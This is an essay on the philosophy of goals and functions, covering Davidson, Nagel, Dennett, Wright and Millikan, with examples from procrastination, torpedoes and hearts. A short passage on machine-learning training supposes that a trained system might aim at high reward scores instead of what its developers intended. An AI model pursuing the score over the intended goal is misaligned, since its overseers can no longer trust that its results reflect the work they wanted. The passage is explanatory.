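# Does attributing a goal to a system require an account of how the goal arose?

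## What the question asks

People often explain things by their purpose. The heart beats to move blood, a patient forgets his appointments to avoid a painful subject, a ministry orders another review to put off a decision, and a chess program gives up its queen to force mate. Philosophers call such explanations teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end, and have long disagreed about what makes them true. A goal may have arisen through natural selection, learning, design or childhood experience. Part of the disagreement is about whether a system's having a goal depends on this history or only on its present behaviour and organisation.

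In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), an Astral Codex Ten blog post against the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does, Scott Alexander describes a student who writes every term paper the night before, gets terrible grades and may not finish college. Alexander complains that self-help gurus would tell the student the habit must secretly benefit him. Perhaps his overly strict father wants him to graduate, and he is trying to fail as a rebellion he doesn't admit even to himself. Alexander grants that something like this might sometimes be true, but he thinks the explanation is more often hyperbolic discounting, in which the student gives a reward less weight the longer he has to wait for it, with the weight dropping steeply over the first days and slowly after that.

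In the usual formula, a reward of size *A* that arrives after *D* days has the present value *V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *k* is the person's discount rate. Suppose *k* is 0.25 and a good grade on day 30 is worth 100 to the student. He can get the grade only by staying in to write on day 25, when there is a party worth 70 to him. On day 0 the grade is worth 100/8.5, or about 11.8, and the party 70/7.25, or about 9.7, so he sincerely plans to write. On day 25 the party is worth 70, while the grade, still five days off, is worth 100/2.25, or about 44. He therefore goes to the party, and the calculation includes nothing about his father.

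Research on procrastination gives the discounting account limited support. In *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, Zhang and Ma (2024) examined the records of 84 New York University students who had a 109-day semester to complete seven hours as research participants, and afterwards had them choose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. Students who discounted more steeply did their hours later on average, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. (The steepest discounter in the sample had a rate of about 0.25, the figure in the example above.) In the experiments in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* (2022), how steeply people discounted future effort predicted their delays, but how steeply they discounted future reward did not. In *The Nature of Procrastination* (2007), Steel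 pooled 691 correlations and found only a weak link between procrastination and rebelliousness, but strong links with impulsiveness and with the delay before a task pays off. These findings concern differences among people, so they make the rebellion account a poor first guess but cannot rule out that this particular student is rebelling and hiding it from himself, which a questionnaire would miss.

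### Effect, function, goal and motive

The self-help guru infers a hidden wish from a result of the habit, and in doing so slides across several distinctions.

An effect is anything the behaviour brings about. The student's delays bring him bad grades, free evenings and rows at home. A goal is an outcome the behaviour is directed at, whether or not he reaches it. If his delays are directed at failing and a lenient professor passes him anyway, failing was still his goal, although it is not among the effects. On the discounting account, failing is an effect but nobody's goal. A motive is a mental state, such as a wish, that leads a person to act. The wish to defy his father would be a motive, and his father's defeat would be the corresponding goal. Many biologists and philosophers also attribute goals where they see no motives. They say that a bacterium moves in order to reach water with more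 oxygen, without supposing that it wishes for oxygen.

A function is what a part, trait or behaviour is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes the mainstream view among philosophers of biology, which is that a trait's function is the effect that explains, through natural selection, why the trait exists or persists. Some of these philosophers define function by effects that helped ancestors with the trait, others by effects that tend to preserve the trait from now on. If the first definition is extended from natural selection to learning, the student's delays could have a function he never aimed at. For example, if the habit took hold because each postponement brought him an evening's relief, relief would be its function.

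Goals and functions often coincide, but not always. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. He also discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lamps can establish that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright took the movement's function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the advantage more probably lay in something else that varies with light, such as safety from predators, but he agrees that a behaviour's function can be something that correlates with its goal.

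### Three claims about origin

Someone who insists that the student's childhood matters to whether he is rebelling could mean any of three things.

The *constitutive claim* is that having a certain origin is part of what it is to have a goal. It implies that the student is delaying in order to defy his father only if his delays grew out of the right past, such as years when dawdling was the only resistance that worked. Without that past, he would not be rebelling, even if everything now in his head were the same.

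The *explanatory claim* is that a goal explains behaviour only if some causal process links the two. The student may want to spite his father, and every late paper may in fact do so, but the papers may still be late for another reason. The claim doesn't specify the kind of causal process, which could be a current wish to spite his father or a history of learning in which his father's annoyance sustained the habit.

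The *evidential claim* is that nobody can reliably identify a goal without knowing something about how it arose. A rebel and someone who steeply discounts the future may hand in equally bad papers at the same time. If the claim is right, an observer would need to know their life histories to tell them apart.

One can accept one of these claims and deny another. A therapist might think that the rebellion consists entirely in a wish now active in the student, but that she would never find so well hidden a wish without hearing about his childhood. She accepts the evidential claim and denies the constitutive one. One can also accept the constitutive claim and deny the evidential one. A banknote is genuine only if the central bank issued it, which is a fact about its past, but a cashier can check it by its watermark. He has to know that notes with the watermark come from the central bank, but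 he doesn't need to know where this note has been. Similarly, a philosopher could hold that only the right past makes the student a rebel, but that his present conduct is enough to show that he is one. For instance, he might write his papers early in any course his father has not heard of. A person who accepts only the explanatory claim requires that the wish cause the delay, but not that the wish have any particular origin.

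The constitutive and evidential questions are easily confused, as Ernest Nagel's objection to Ernst Mayr shows. Mayr, a biologist, held that a process such as a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched is goal-directed because an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it to an endpoint. Nagel, a philosopher, objected in 1977 that nobody can observe the program, yet people reliably judge which processes have goals, so they must base the judgement on something else. He wanted a definition to match that basis, and his own theory looked to how a system behaves and is organised. Okasha answers that this conflates what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. We may well tell by watching the salmon, even if control by an internal program is what makes its return goal-directed. How we tell is at best a defeasible guide to what goal-directedness is. Okasha also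 has doubts about Mayr's genetic programs, but for different reasons. His criticism of Nagel would apply equally to the therapist if she argued that the student's childhood must be part of his goal because she can find the goal only through his childhood.

### Present cause and origin

Mayr's phrase "evolved program" refers to both a present cause and an origin. A present cause, as used here, is a state now inside the system that produces the behaviour, however that state arose. In the salmon, it is the program that now steers the fish. An origin is the past process that produced the system or its behaviour. For the salmon's program, it is evolution among the salmon's ancestors.

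The American psychologist Gordon Allport built a theory of personality on this separation. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued against psychoanalysts and others who traced every adult motive to a few drives of infancy. He granted that each motive begins in the past, but held that the tie breaks as the person matures and that any remaining tie is "historical, not functional". A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker and still craves the sea. A student takes up a subject to please his parents and ends up absorbed in it for life. Allport summed up his view as "whatever drives, drives now". He also cited animal experiments. In one, an investigator irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution, and the rats began scratching. A month after the experiment began, they were still scratching far more than usual, though a microscope showed no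 trace of irritation.

The rats are good evidence that an activity can outlast what started it, but weaker evidence about what keeps it going, since a habit would look the same as a new motive. Allport thought history was less informative about motives than a study of their present structure, but not useless. His theory also does not settle the constitutive claim, because a defender can agree that whatever drives the banker drives him now and still hold that the state driving him counts as a longing for the sea partly because of its past.

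Alexander's two accounts compete only if they concern the same period. The student may have begun to dawdle at fifteen to annoy his father. Six years later the two get on well, and he dawdles because parties come sooner than grades. Rebellion is then the origin of the habit, and discounting is its present cause. It is just as easy to imagine the reverse, in which a boy who at first simply disliked homework discovers how much his lateness upsets his father and keeps it up for that reason. Steep discounting has an origin too, in the student's genes, his upbringing or both, but one can measure his discount rate without knowing which, as Zhang and Ma did with their students by offering them choices about money.

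### Davidson's "because"

Suppose the student does now wish to defy his father. Having that wish is not enough to make it the reason his papers are late. The best-known argument for this point comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Many philosophers at the time were convinced that a reason for acting could not cause anything. The chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson the main credit for overturning that consensus, so thoroughly that people now often take the view that reasons are causes to be obviously true.

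For Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward something, such as wanting it, valuing it or feeling bound to it, and believes that the action is of a kind to serve it. This attitude and belief explain the action under some descriptions but not others. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are three descriptions of one action. Wanting to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler.

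The next step in Davidson's argument bears on the student. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet exercise for a different reason, such as the company at the gym. So a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not act for that reason. Acting for a reason means acting because of it, and Davidson concludes that the want and the belief must *cause* the action. His opponents said that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm when we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson replied that this pattern leaves open how the reason and the action are connected, since the driver may be nearing a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raise his arm, but not for that reason.

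A student resents his father, knows that failing his degree would hurt his father, and starts his papers at midnight. He is rebelling only if he starts late because of the resentment. His own opinion about why he starts late is evidence, but it does not settle the question. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and who is mistaken about which of these motives led to the poisoning.

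Speaks (2004) observes in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the argument rests mainly on the lack of a real alternative, but at least one critic thinks there is one. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, a causal theorist who wants to explain why a person acted on one reason rather than another must add that some reasons have more motivational strength, and an opponent of the causal theory can say that too. Causation is also not sufficient for acting on a reason, as Davidson himself came to stress. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused him to let go, but he has not done so intentionally. They must cause the action "in the right way", and that phrase has proved hard to spell out.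 Despite both difficulties, it remains true that a person can have a motive and behave in a way that fits it without acting on it.

Davidson's argument supports a present cause but doesn't address how that cause arose. The student's wish may go back to a scene at the dinner table when he was six, a novel he read last month or a blow on the head, and the "because" holds equally well in each case. Davidson does discuss what sets an action off at a given moment, such as a desire to hurt someone that springs up when that person angers him, but this concerns only timing. He even allows that we may not know the triggering event, just as we may know that a bridge fell because of a structural defect without knowing what finally brought it down. None of this supports or undermines the constitutive claim. The argument also applies only to creatures with wants and beliefs, so it doesn't bear on the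 purposes of hearts and bacteria.

### How a machine-learning system is trained

In a trained AI system, present cause and origin correspond to the finished system and the process that made it, which engineers handle separately. A neural network is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a sentence or a camera image, into an output. It contains adjustable numbers, the *weights*, sometimes many billions of them, which typically start out random and change during training. In one kind of training, the developers supply *examples*, such as passages of text with the next word covered up. The network gives each possible word a probability. A program then measures the error, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced it, and shifts the weights a little in that direction. After an enormous number of these steps, the predictions become good.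 In another kind, reinforcement learning, the system tries something, such as a move in a game or a reply to a question, and a person or a program gives it a score, called the *reward*. The weights shift so that actions with high scores become more likely. The *policy* is the resulting rule, fixed by the weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Large language models usually learn from examples first and then go through "post-training", further refinement that often uses rewards. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly depend on post-training. When training stops, the weights remain and, together with each new input, produce what the system does, but they contain no itemized record of the examples and rewards that shaped them. The word "reward" can also mislead, because the score is a number that determines how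 the weights change, and the system need not want or even register it. The finished system might aim at high scores, at what the developers meant the scores to encourage, or at something else.

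## Goals identified by present behaviour and organisation

One way to identify a system's goals is to look at what it does, without considering how it arose. Some philosophers and engineers go further and reject the constitutive claim. On their view, two machines that work in exactly the same way have the same goals, whatever their designers wanted, and a machine assembled by accident could also have a goal. The idea gained support in the 1940s, when engineers were building weapons that could follow their targets.

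### Negative feedback

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces one founding paper to a wartime project on which the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked with Julian Bigelow. They tried to build a device that would predict from an enemy aircraft's path where it would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the difference between the current state of things and a goal.

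In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, by its outputs and their relation to its inputs, leaving aside its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed at a final condition, such as contact with a target. They admitted that this definition was vague, and used "teleological" more exactly, only for behaviour controlled by the object's present margin of error with respect to the goal.

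Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the left of a ship, and each correction removes half the error. The error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If the ship turns, the error grows and the torpedo turns after it. In general, if each correction removes a share *g* of the error *e*, the next error is (1 − *g*)*e*. Engineers call the feedback negative because the correction works against the error. If *g* is greater than 2, every correction overshoots by more than the original error. With a *g* of 2.2, 10 degrees to the left becomes 12 to the right and then 14.4 to the left. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that swings more and more widely in this way until it misses. They compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he brings a glass to his mouth and spills the water.

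The definition does not depend on what a system was designed for. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement has no goal because its hands do not move towards any final position, whereas a torpedo that seeks its target does have a goal. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener added that a weapon could turn out to hunt innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

Even on the account in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", feedback during the act cannot be necessary for having a goal. The paper classes a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful, though not as teleological, and the strike is over too quickly for signals from the frog's eyes to correct it. The frog needs a signal from the fly only before it strikes.

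### Nagel's three conditions

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff looked for what a person pursuing an end has in common with organisms that have no intentions and with automatic machines. His answer involved what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if the grain a chicken pecks at had been a centimetre further left, the peck would have landed a centimetre further left too. Ernest Nagel built on this work with a theory that has three conditions.

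A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. The third condition, *orthogonality*, is that the variables controlling the behaviour are independent, so that within limits each can have any value at a given moment, whatever values the others have at that moment.

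Nagel's standard example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out and the muscles release water into the blood. The system is plastic because it can return to 90 per cent from above or below, through the kidneys, the muscles or both. It is persistent because, when the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys and muscles change their rates in the direction and by the amount needed. It is also meant to be orthogonal, in that no law of nature by itself ties the amount of water in the blood to the rate at which the kidneys remove it. In a healthy animal the kidneys remove more water when the blood contains more, but in a diseased animal they may not.

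A marble in a bowl passes the first two tests, because it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if flicked. It is meant to fail the third, because its position determines the force on it. In a shallow round bowl of radius *R*, a marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the centre feels a force of about *mgx*/*R* towards the bottom, where *g* is now the acceleration due to gravity. Nagel wanted to exclude the marble because almost any process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent, and a term that applied to all of them would distinguish nothing. Others are willing to count the marble as goal-directed. Nagel himself held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on the range of disturbances a system can compensate for, and one could say that the marble has a goal to a very slight degree.

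In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers which variables have to be independent and finds fault with each possible answer. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because the temperature that alters the band's length is independent of gravity. If two independent forces must restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still counts. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes that pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood. Requiring the response to be independent of the disturbance also excludes the kidneys, because what they do depends on how much the animal has drunk.

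Nagel tried to meet this last problem by exempting any dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine, spread as it speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the link between them depends on how the parts fit together and not on laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, since smashing the bowl destroys the link between the marble's displacement and the force that returns it. He also thinks requiring a complicated link would not help. He imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it has no more of a goal than any other pendulum.

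Bedau's examples are convincing against independence as the mark of a goal, but the marble also differs from the kidneys in that the energy carrying it back down comes from the push that sent it up. Rosenblueth and colleagues class such behaviour as passive, and in their scheme only active behaviour, for which the object itself supplies the energy, can be purposeful. The pendulum with the magnet is passive for the same reason. But they also class a bird's soaring as passive, because the bird only controls energy that remains outside it, even though a vulture soaring towards a carcass seems to have a goal.

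Bedau thinks the marble lacks a goal at least partly because its return to the bottom need not be good for anything. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves just as it did before, but its movement now benefits the creature and contributes to a goal. This proposal doesn't mention origin either, but it defines goals partly by value rather than by causal organisation alone. It also has trouble with a torpedo that is still homing in on a ship after everyone who stood to gain from the attack has died, since the torpedo still seems to have its goal.

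### Missed goals and multiple goals

Systems often miss their goals. A torpedo that swings out of control was aiming at the ship, although it does not reach the ship by any route. Sometimes there is nothing to reach, as with a salmon whose home stream has dried up, a case Okasha mentions. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole, where the cat cannot be getting feedback from a mouse because there is none.

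Dropping the requirement of success is not enough, because behaviour that achieves nothing fits many goals. The crouching cat could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. If having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, nothing in the crouching makes it true that the goal is a mouse rather than a bird, so the problem is not only that an observer cannot tell which.

A related difficulty arises when a system succeeds, because a system that reaches one outcome usually reaches others too. When the kidneys bring the blood back down to 90 per cent water, they also bring everything else in it back up to 10 per cent, and they fill the bladder. The first two outcomes are the same state described in two ways, so either can be called the goal. Filling the bladder is a different outcome, which a disturbance can separate from the other two. When an animal is short of water, its kidneys produce less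 urine but continue to regulate the water level in its blood. In Wright's plankton example, artificial lamps separated light from oxygen in the same way.

The natural reply to the problem of the cat at an empty mousehole is to count what the cat would do as well as what it does. On this proposal, the cat is after a mouse if it would chase and catch one that appeared. Nagel sometimes described the kidneys this way, by what they would have done if the blood had contained more water.

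Scheffler saw that the proposal attributes too many goals. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching at a mousehole to get cream. One can improve the proposal by asking what the crouching depends on. Suppose the cat would leave if someone plugged the hole or removed the smell of mice, but not if they took away all the cream in the house. That would be a good reason to say it is waiting for mice.

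The proposal also excludes too much. Tugby imagines that the owner would offer the cat some salmon just as a mouse appeared, and that the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat was waiting for a mouse, but it would not have caught one. He points out that philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define dispositions, such as fragility. C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live now, though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis responded by stipulating that the object keeps the internal property behind the disposition for as long as the test takes. Similarly, one could stipulate that the cat's present psychological state lasts until the chase is over.

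This deals with the salmon, but not with interference from outside the animal. A bird of prey may be trying to kill its victims but only ever wound them, because shadows disorient it. A condition that nothing gets in the way would need an endless list of possible obstacles. Defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome doesn't help, because it is trivially true that the bird would kill its prey, or fly to the moon, unless something prevented it. Requiring that the animal keep its goal makes the definition circular. These counterexamples are a bigger problem for the definition than for tests of what animals would do, since an experimenter can usually check for salmon and shadows.

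Okasha prefers to look at the system's inner states. A system can produce goal-directed behaviour by representing the goal internally, comparing that representation with the actual state, and changing the actual state to match. The representation need not be conscious. This view allows for a cat seeking a mouse at an empty mousehole, since the cat can represent a mouse that is not there. But Tugby finds it hard to see how very simple systems could literally have representations, and Okasha is unsure whether the view covers a tadpole's development, where the genes would have to represent the adult frog. The view also needs an account of what makes an inner state represent mice and not birds.

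### Goal-directedness as an irreducible disposition

Tugby explores a different response, which is to give up defining goals by what would happen. Sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and some philosophers think its solubility is a real property that explains why it would dissolve, not just shorthand for the fact that it would. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be an irreducible disposition of this sort, or "power", which a complex system can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles.

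A power is for a particular result, even if that result never occurs. The cat at the empty hole could therefore have the goal of catching a mouse, much as sugar is soluble while it is dry. The offer of salmon might remove the power or interfere with it, but would not show that the cat never had it. Like Nagel's theory, this one treats having a goal as a fact about the system as it is now.

Philosophers who believe in powers disagree about what it is for a power to be directed at a result. Some liken it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Others take it to be a relation between properties, such as solubility and dissolving, and still others treat it as basic. On all of these views the cat's goal has a definite object, but none of them provides a way to identify it, so someone who wonders whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird still has to run the same tests.

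The theory also gives up the feature that had made feedback attractive, the prospect of explaining goals in terms that did not already include them. Tugby concedes that it may also fail to cover goals that are impossible to achieve. An inventor can spend years trying to build a perpetual-motion machine, but it is doubtful that she has a power to build one.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether a system has a goal that requires no view about what is inside the system. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, quote his definition of the *intentional stance*, the strategy of interpreting an entity's behaviour "by treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The observer works out what the system should believe, given its situation, and what it should want, then predicts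 that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. For Dennett, the system has the goal if such predictions are reliable and better than those of rival descriptions, and no deeper fact determines whether it has the goal.

Assuming that a chess program aims to win helps its opponent predict a strong move, even if he has never seen the code and could not trace the electronics in time. Assuming that the marble wants to reach the bottom adds nothing, because mechanics already predicts where it will roll. This test therefore excludes the marble without any appeal to independent variables.

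McGregor and Chrisley argue that even an observer with no habit of seeing minds would arrive at something like the intentional stance. They imagine a scientist who understands only physical concepts and is studying an unfamiliar blob on a floor beneath two chutes, 10 centimetres apart. In each trial a ball comes out of one chute within five seconds, and in over 90 per cent of trials the blob is under that chute by then. She has no record of the blob's path, but she knows its top speed.

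Suppose the top speed is 2 centimetres per second, and she wants to know where the blob will be after three seconds in a trial where the ball will come out on the left. The blob then has two seconds left to get under the left-hand chute, so it must be within 4 centimetres of that spot. The spot is 5 centimetres from the line halfway between the chutes, so the blob must already be on the left. She has predicted where the blob will be from the outcome it will reach, without knowing anything about its insides.

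In a second version, she also knows what can causally affect the blob. She then does better by asking which behaviour would produce the outcome in a world that may differ from the real one. This other world plays the role of a belief, which can be false.

The data are imaginary, but the argument makes it plausible that goals are more than a human way of talking. But working backwards from an outcome does not distinguish the blob from the marble, because someone who knows that the marble always ends up at the bottom can work backwards from that outcome too. Dennett has to rely on the comparison with rival descriptions, and that comparison seems to bring in the observer.

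### Whether goals depend on the observer

A being might know the position of every particle in a cat and calculate the cat's movements from physics. It would gain nothing by supposing that the cat was after a mouse. If having a goal depends on which description predicts best, the cat seems to have a goal for us but not for this being. Dennett replies that the being would miss a real pattern. The muscle movements used to catch mice vary from cat to cat and day to day, and a forecast of the particles does not show what these episodes have in common.

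According to Okasha, statements about goals in biology may describe objective facts, reflect a human bias, or serve as a useful heuristic, a way of thinking that helps research even if it isn't literally true. He has doubts about the first possibility for the broad class of processes Nagel had in mind. Knowing how a salmon finds its stream doesn't help us understand how a salamander regrows a limb, and we may group the two together only because they strike us in the same way. Psychological studies suggest that people tend from a young age to see purposes where there are none. But these doubts are about whether goal-directed processes form a single natural kind. It could be an objective fact that the salmon is heading for its stream even if it had nothing important in common with the salamander.

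Bias is easiest to show when an experiment overturns the attribution. Spiders of the genus *Portia* appear to survey the ground carefully before making detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments show that they choose a direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, rather than planning a route. It would be wrong to credit the spider with a plan, though it could still be right to say that its movements are directed at reaching the prey.

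The heuristic option suits evolutionary biologists who describe an organism as trying to leave as many offspring as it can. They use "goal" for what the organism's traits evolved to do, so they already rely on origin. But Okasha's examples also bear on Dennett. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, as the parasite's life cycle requires. A biologist who assumes that everything the ant does serves one goal will misunderstand its behaviour. The assumption works for most organisms because their traits work together, and she can't make it work for this ant by adopting a different attitude.

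Bedau makes a similar point against the idea that goals exist only relative to human interests. Undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and a person who is fascinated by a marble does not give it a goal. Dennett can agree, because attributing goals to an undiscovered animal would predict its behaviour even if nobody ever made the attribution. But he must refer to a predictor with limited knowledge and time, since a predictor without those limits could always do at least as well using physics. To that extent his standard for having a goal depends on observers, though facts about the animal determine whether it meets that standard.

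### What the present system must include

An account of a system's goal that leaves out its origin can still draw on how the system is organised, as well as on what it has been seen to do. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a machine that is set to strike a shining object but is insensitive to light. A second machine could steer by the light. If the object stays still, both machines may follow the same path and hit it. If the object moves, only the second will turn, because the first has no part that lets light affect its steering.

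Nagel and Tugby both need facts about how a system would respond to disturbance and which present causes would produce that response. Dennett requires the least knowledge of a system's internal workings, but he too needs predictions that hold in situations nobody has yet observed. All three can therefore reject the constitutive claim and accept the explanatory one. They can also treat history as evidence. For example, the designer's drawings may show what the second machine would do if the object moved, without an engineer having to move it, but only if the builder followed them.

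## Purposes defined by what produced the behaviour

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound at every beat. It seems right to say that it beats in order to pump blood, but nobody thinks it beats in order to make the sound. Larry Wright, the philosopher behind the plankton example, thought that only the pumping helps to explain why the heart is there. He built this idea into his definitions of goals and functions, in articles from 1972 and 1973 and in the book *Teleological Explanations* (1976).

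### Wright's definitions

Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, a chapter with the same title as Wright's book, quotes his definition of goal-directed behaviour. A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, finds the same two conditions in Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964).

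Suppose a rabbit runs from a fox. Its running tends to take it to its burrow and to flatten the grass. If the burrow had been on the left, the rabbit would have run left, because that would have saved it. If the grass had been too stiff to flatten, the rabbit would still have run the same way. So safety is its goal and flattening the grass is a side effect, because the rabbit runs because running tends to save it, not because it tends to flatten grass.

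The definition does not require the future to cause the present. It explains the rabbit's running by the tendency of such running to lead to safety, not by the rabbit's eventual safety, which may never come about. That tendency already exists when the rabbit sets off. Lowell Nissen argues in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* that this fails to remove the threat of backward causation where animals are concerned. Wright's definition doesn't specify how a tendency to produce something later can move a muscle now, but ordinary causes can fill the gap. In the past, rabbits that ran from foxes survived more often and left young that ran too.

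Nissen's objections about people are harder to answer. He denies that intentional human action occurs because of its tendency to produce a result, and he thinks Wright cannot handle some behaviour aimed at the impossible. For example, nothing an inventor does tends to produce a perpetual-motion machine, so when she tries to build one, she must be acting because she believes her efforts will work, not because they tend to. A definition that covers her has to mention beliefs, which brings it close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason.

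Wright's definition of a function has the same structure. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Manufacturers put wipers on a windscreen because wipers remove water, as Justin Garson notes in *Function and Teleology*, so removing water is their function. Wipers may also squeak, but squeaking isn't their function because nobody fitted them for that purpose. The heart's sound can be useful, since a doctor who hears a murmur may save the patient's life. But making that sound is not a function of the heart, because its usefulness to doctors is not why people have hearts.

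Wright's definition is short. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, philosophers in the 1960s had grown used to definitions at least six lines long. Many of them thought that explaining something meant inferring it from laws and other facts. But we can't infer that an animal has a heart from its need to circulate blood, because something else could have circulated it. For Wright, an explanation only has to rule out some alternatives, or make them less likely, and the context determines which ones. What hearts do can then help explain why animals have them, even if a different kind of pump was possible.

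Godfrey-Smith also credits Wright with insisting on the difference between a function and a lucky benefit. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, gives the example of Bertrand Russell, who survived an aeroplane crash because his smoking had put him in the smoking section. The passengers in the non-smoking section died. Surviving the crash was a benefit of Russell's smoking, but it was not the reason he smoked.

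### Selection as the missing cause

Wright's definition of function has a gap like the one in his definition of a goal. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes the philosopher Robert Cummins, who argues that what the heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence. A heart has to be there before it can pump, so its pumping cannot have put it there. That is true of each heart, but every animal with a heart also had ancestors whose hearts pumped blood before that animal was born.

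Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander include ancestors in their definitions of function. In Godfrey-Smith's rough summary of Millikan's theory, a thing's function is whatever earlier members of its lineage did that explains why the present members exist. The members must be linked by reproduction or copying, and the explanation must involve selection. For Neander, a trait's function is what it did for an organism's ancestors that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Such theories are called etiological, from the Greek word for a cause, and the effect that counts as the function is called a *selected effect*.

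Suppose a few animals in an early population inherited hearts that pumped slightly harder. They could run further, so they lived longer and had more offspring, which inherited the same kind of heart. After many generations, nearly every animal had one. The new hearts were also louder, so loudness spread along with strength. But hearts that pumped as hard would have spread just as well if they had been quiet, and loud hearts that pumped weakly would not have spread. Pumping is therefore the selected effect, and every cause in this story comes before its effect.

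These theories also allow for malfunction. A heart that quivers and moves no blood still has the function of pumping it, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what it can do. Failure can even be the usual outcome, as in Millikan's example of sperm, which Capraru repeats. Sperm exist because earlier sperm fertilised eggs, but most never fertilise one. He adds that the "norm" such hearts and sperm fall short of need not be a command. An average is also a norm in this sense, because things can depart from it.

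Critics of Millikan and Neander often point out that William Harvey worked out that the heart circulates the blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Harvey therefore cannot have meant that natural selection had favoured hearts for doing so. Capraru's remarks about the stomach suggest a reply. Aristotle and the theologian William Paley would have disagreed with modern biologists about where stomachs come from, but all of them would have agreed that stomachs exist because of what they contribute to digestion. Similarly, Harvey could be right about what hearts are for while knowing nothing of how they arose, just as a cashier can recognise a genuine banknote without knowing where it has been. His discovery counts against the evidential claim, at least for hearts, but not against the constitutive one.

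Natural selection may explain less than etiological theories need it to. Elliott Sober argued that selection explains the make-up of a population, such as why most of its members have strong hearts, but not why a particular animal has one. Capraru accepts this argument but thinks an etiological theory can do without selection in Sober's sense. It can appeal instead to events in the animal's own line of descent, such as its ancestors' hearts keeping them alive, which is part of why the animal exists.

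### The leaking hose

Millikan's references to lineages and selection also deal with an objection that Christopher Boorse raised against Wright in 1976. A rubber hose carries chlorine to a scientist's laser. The hose splits, and the escaping gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The split is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise he would have repaired it, and the gas escapes because the split is there. On Wright's definition, the split therefore has the function of releasing gas, which is absurd. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream would wash away if it were not holding up a larger one. On Wright's definition, the small rock has the function of holding up the larger one.

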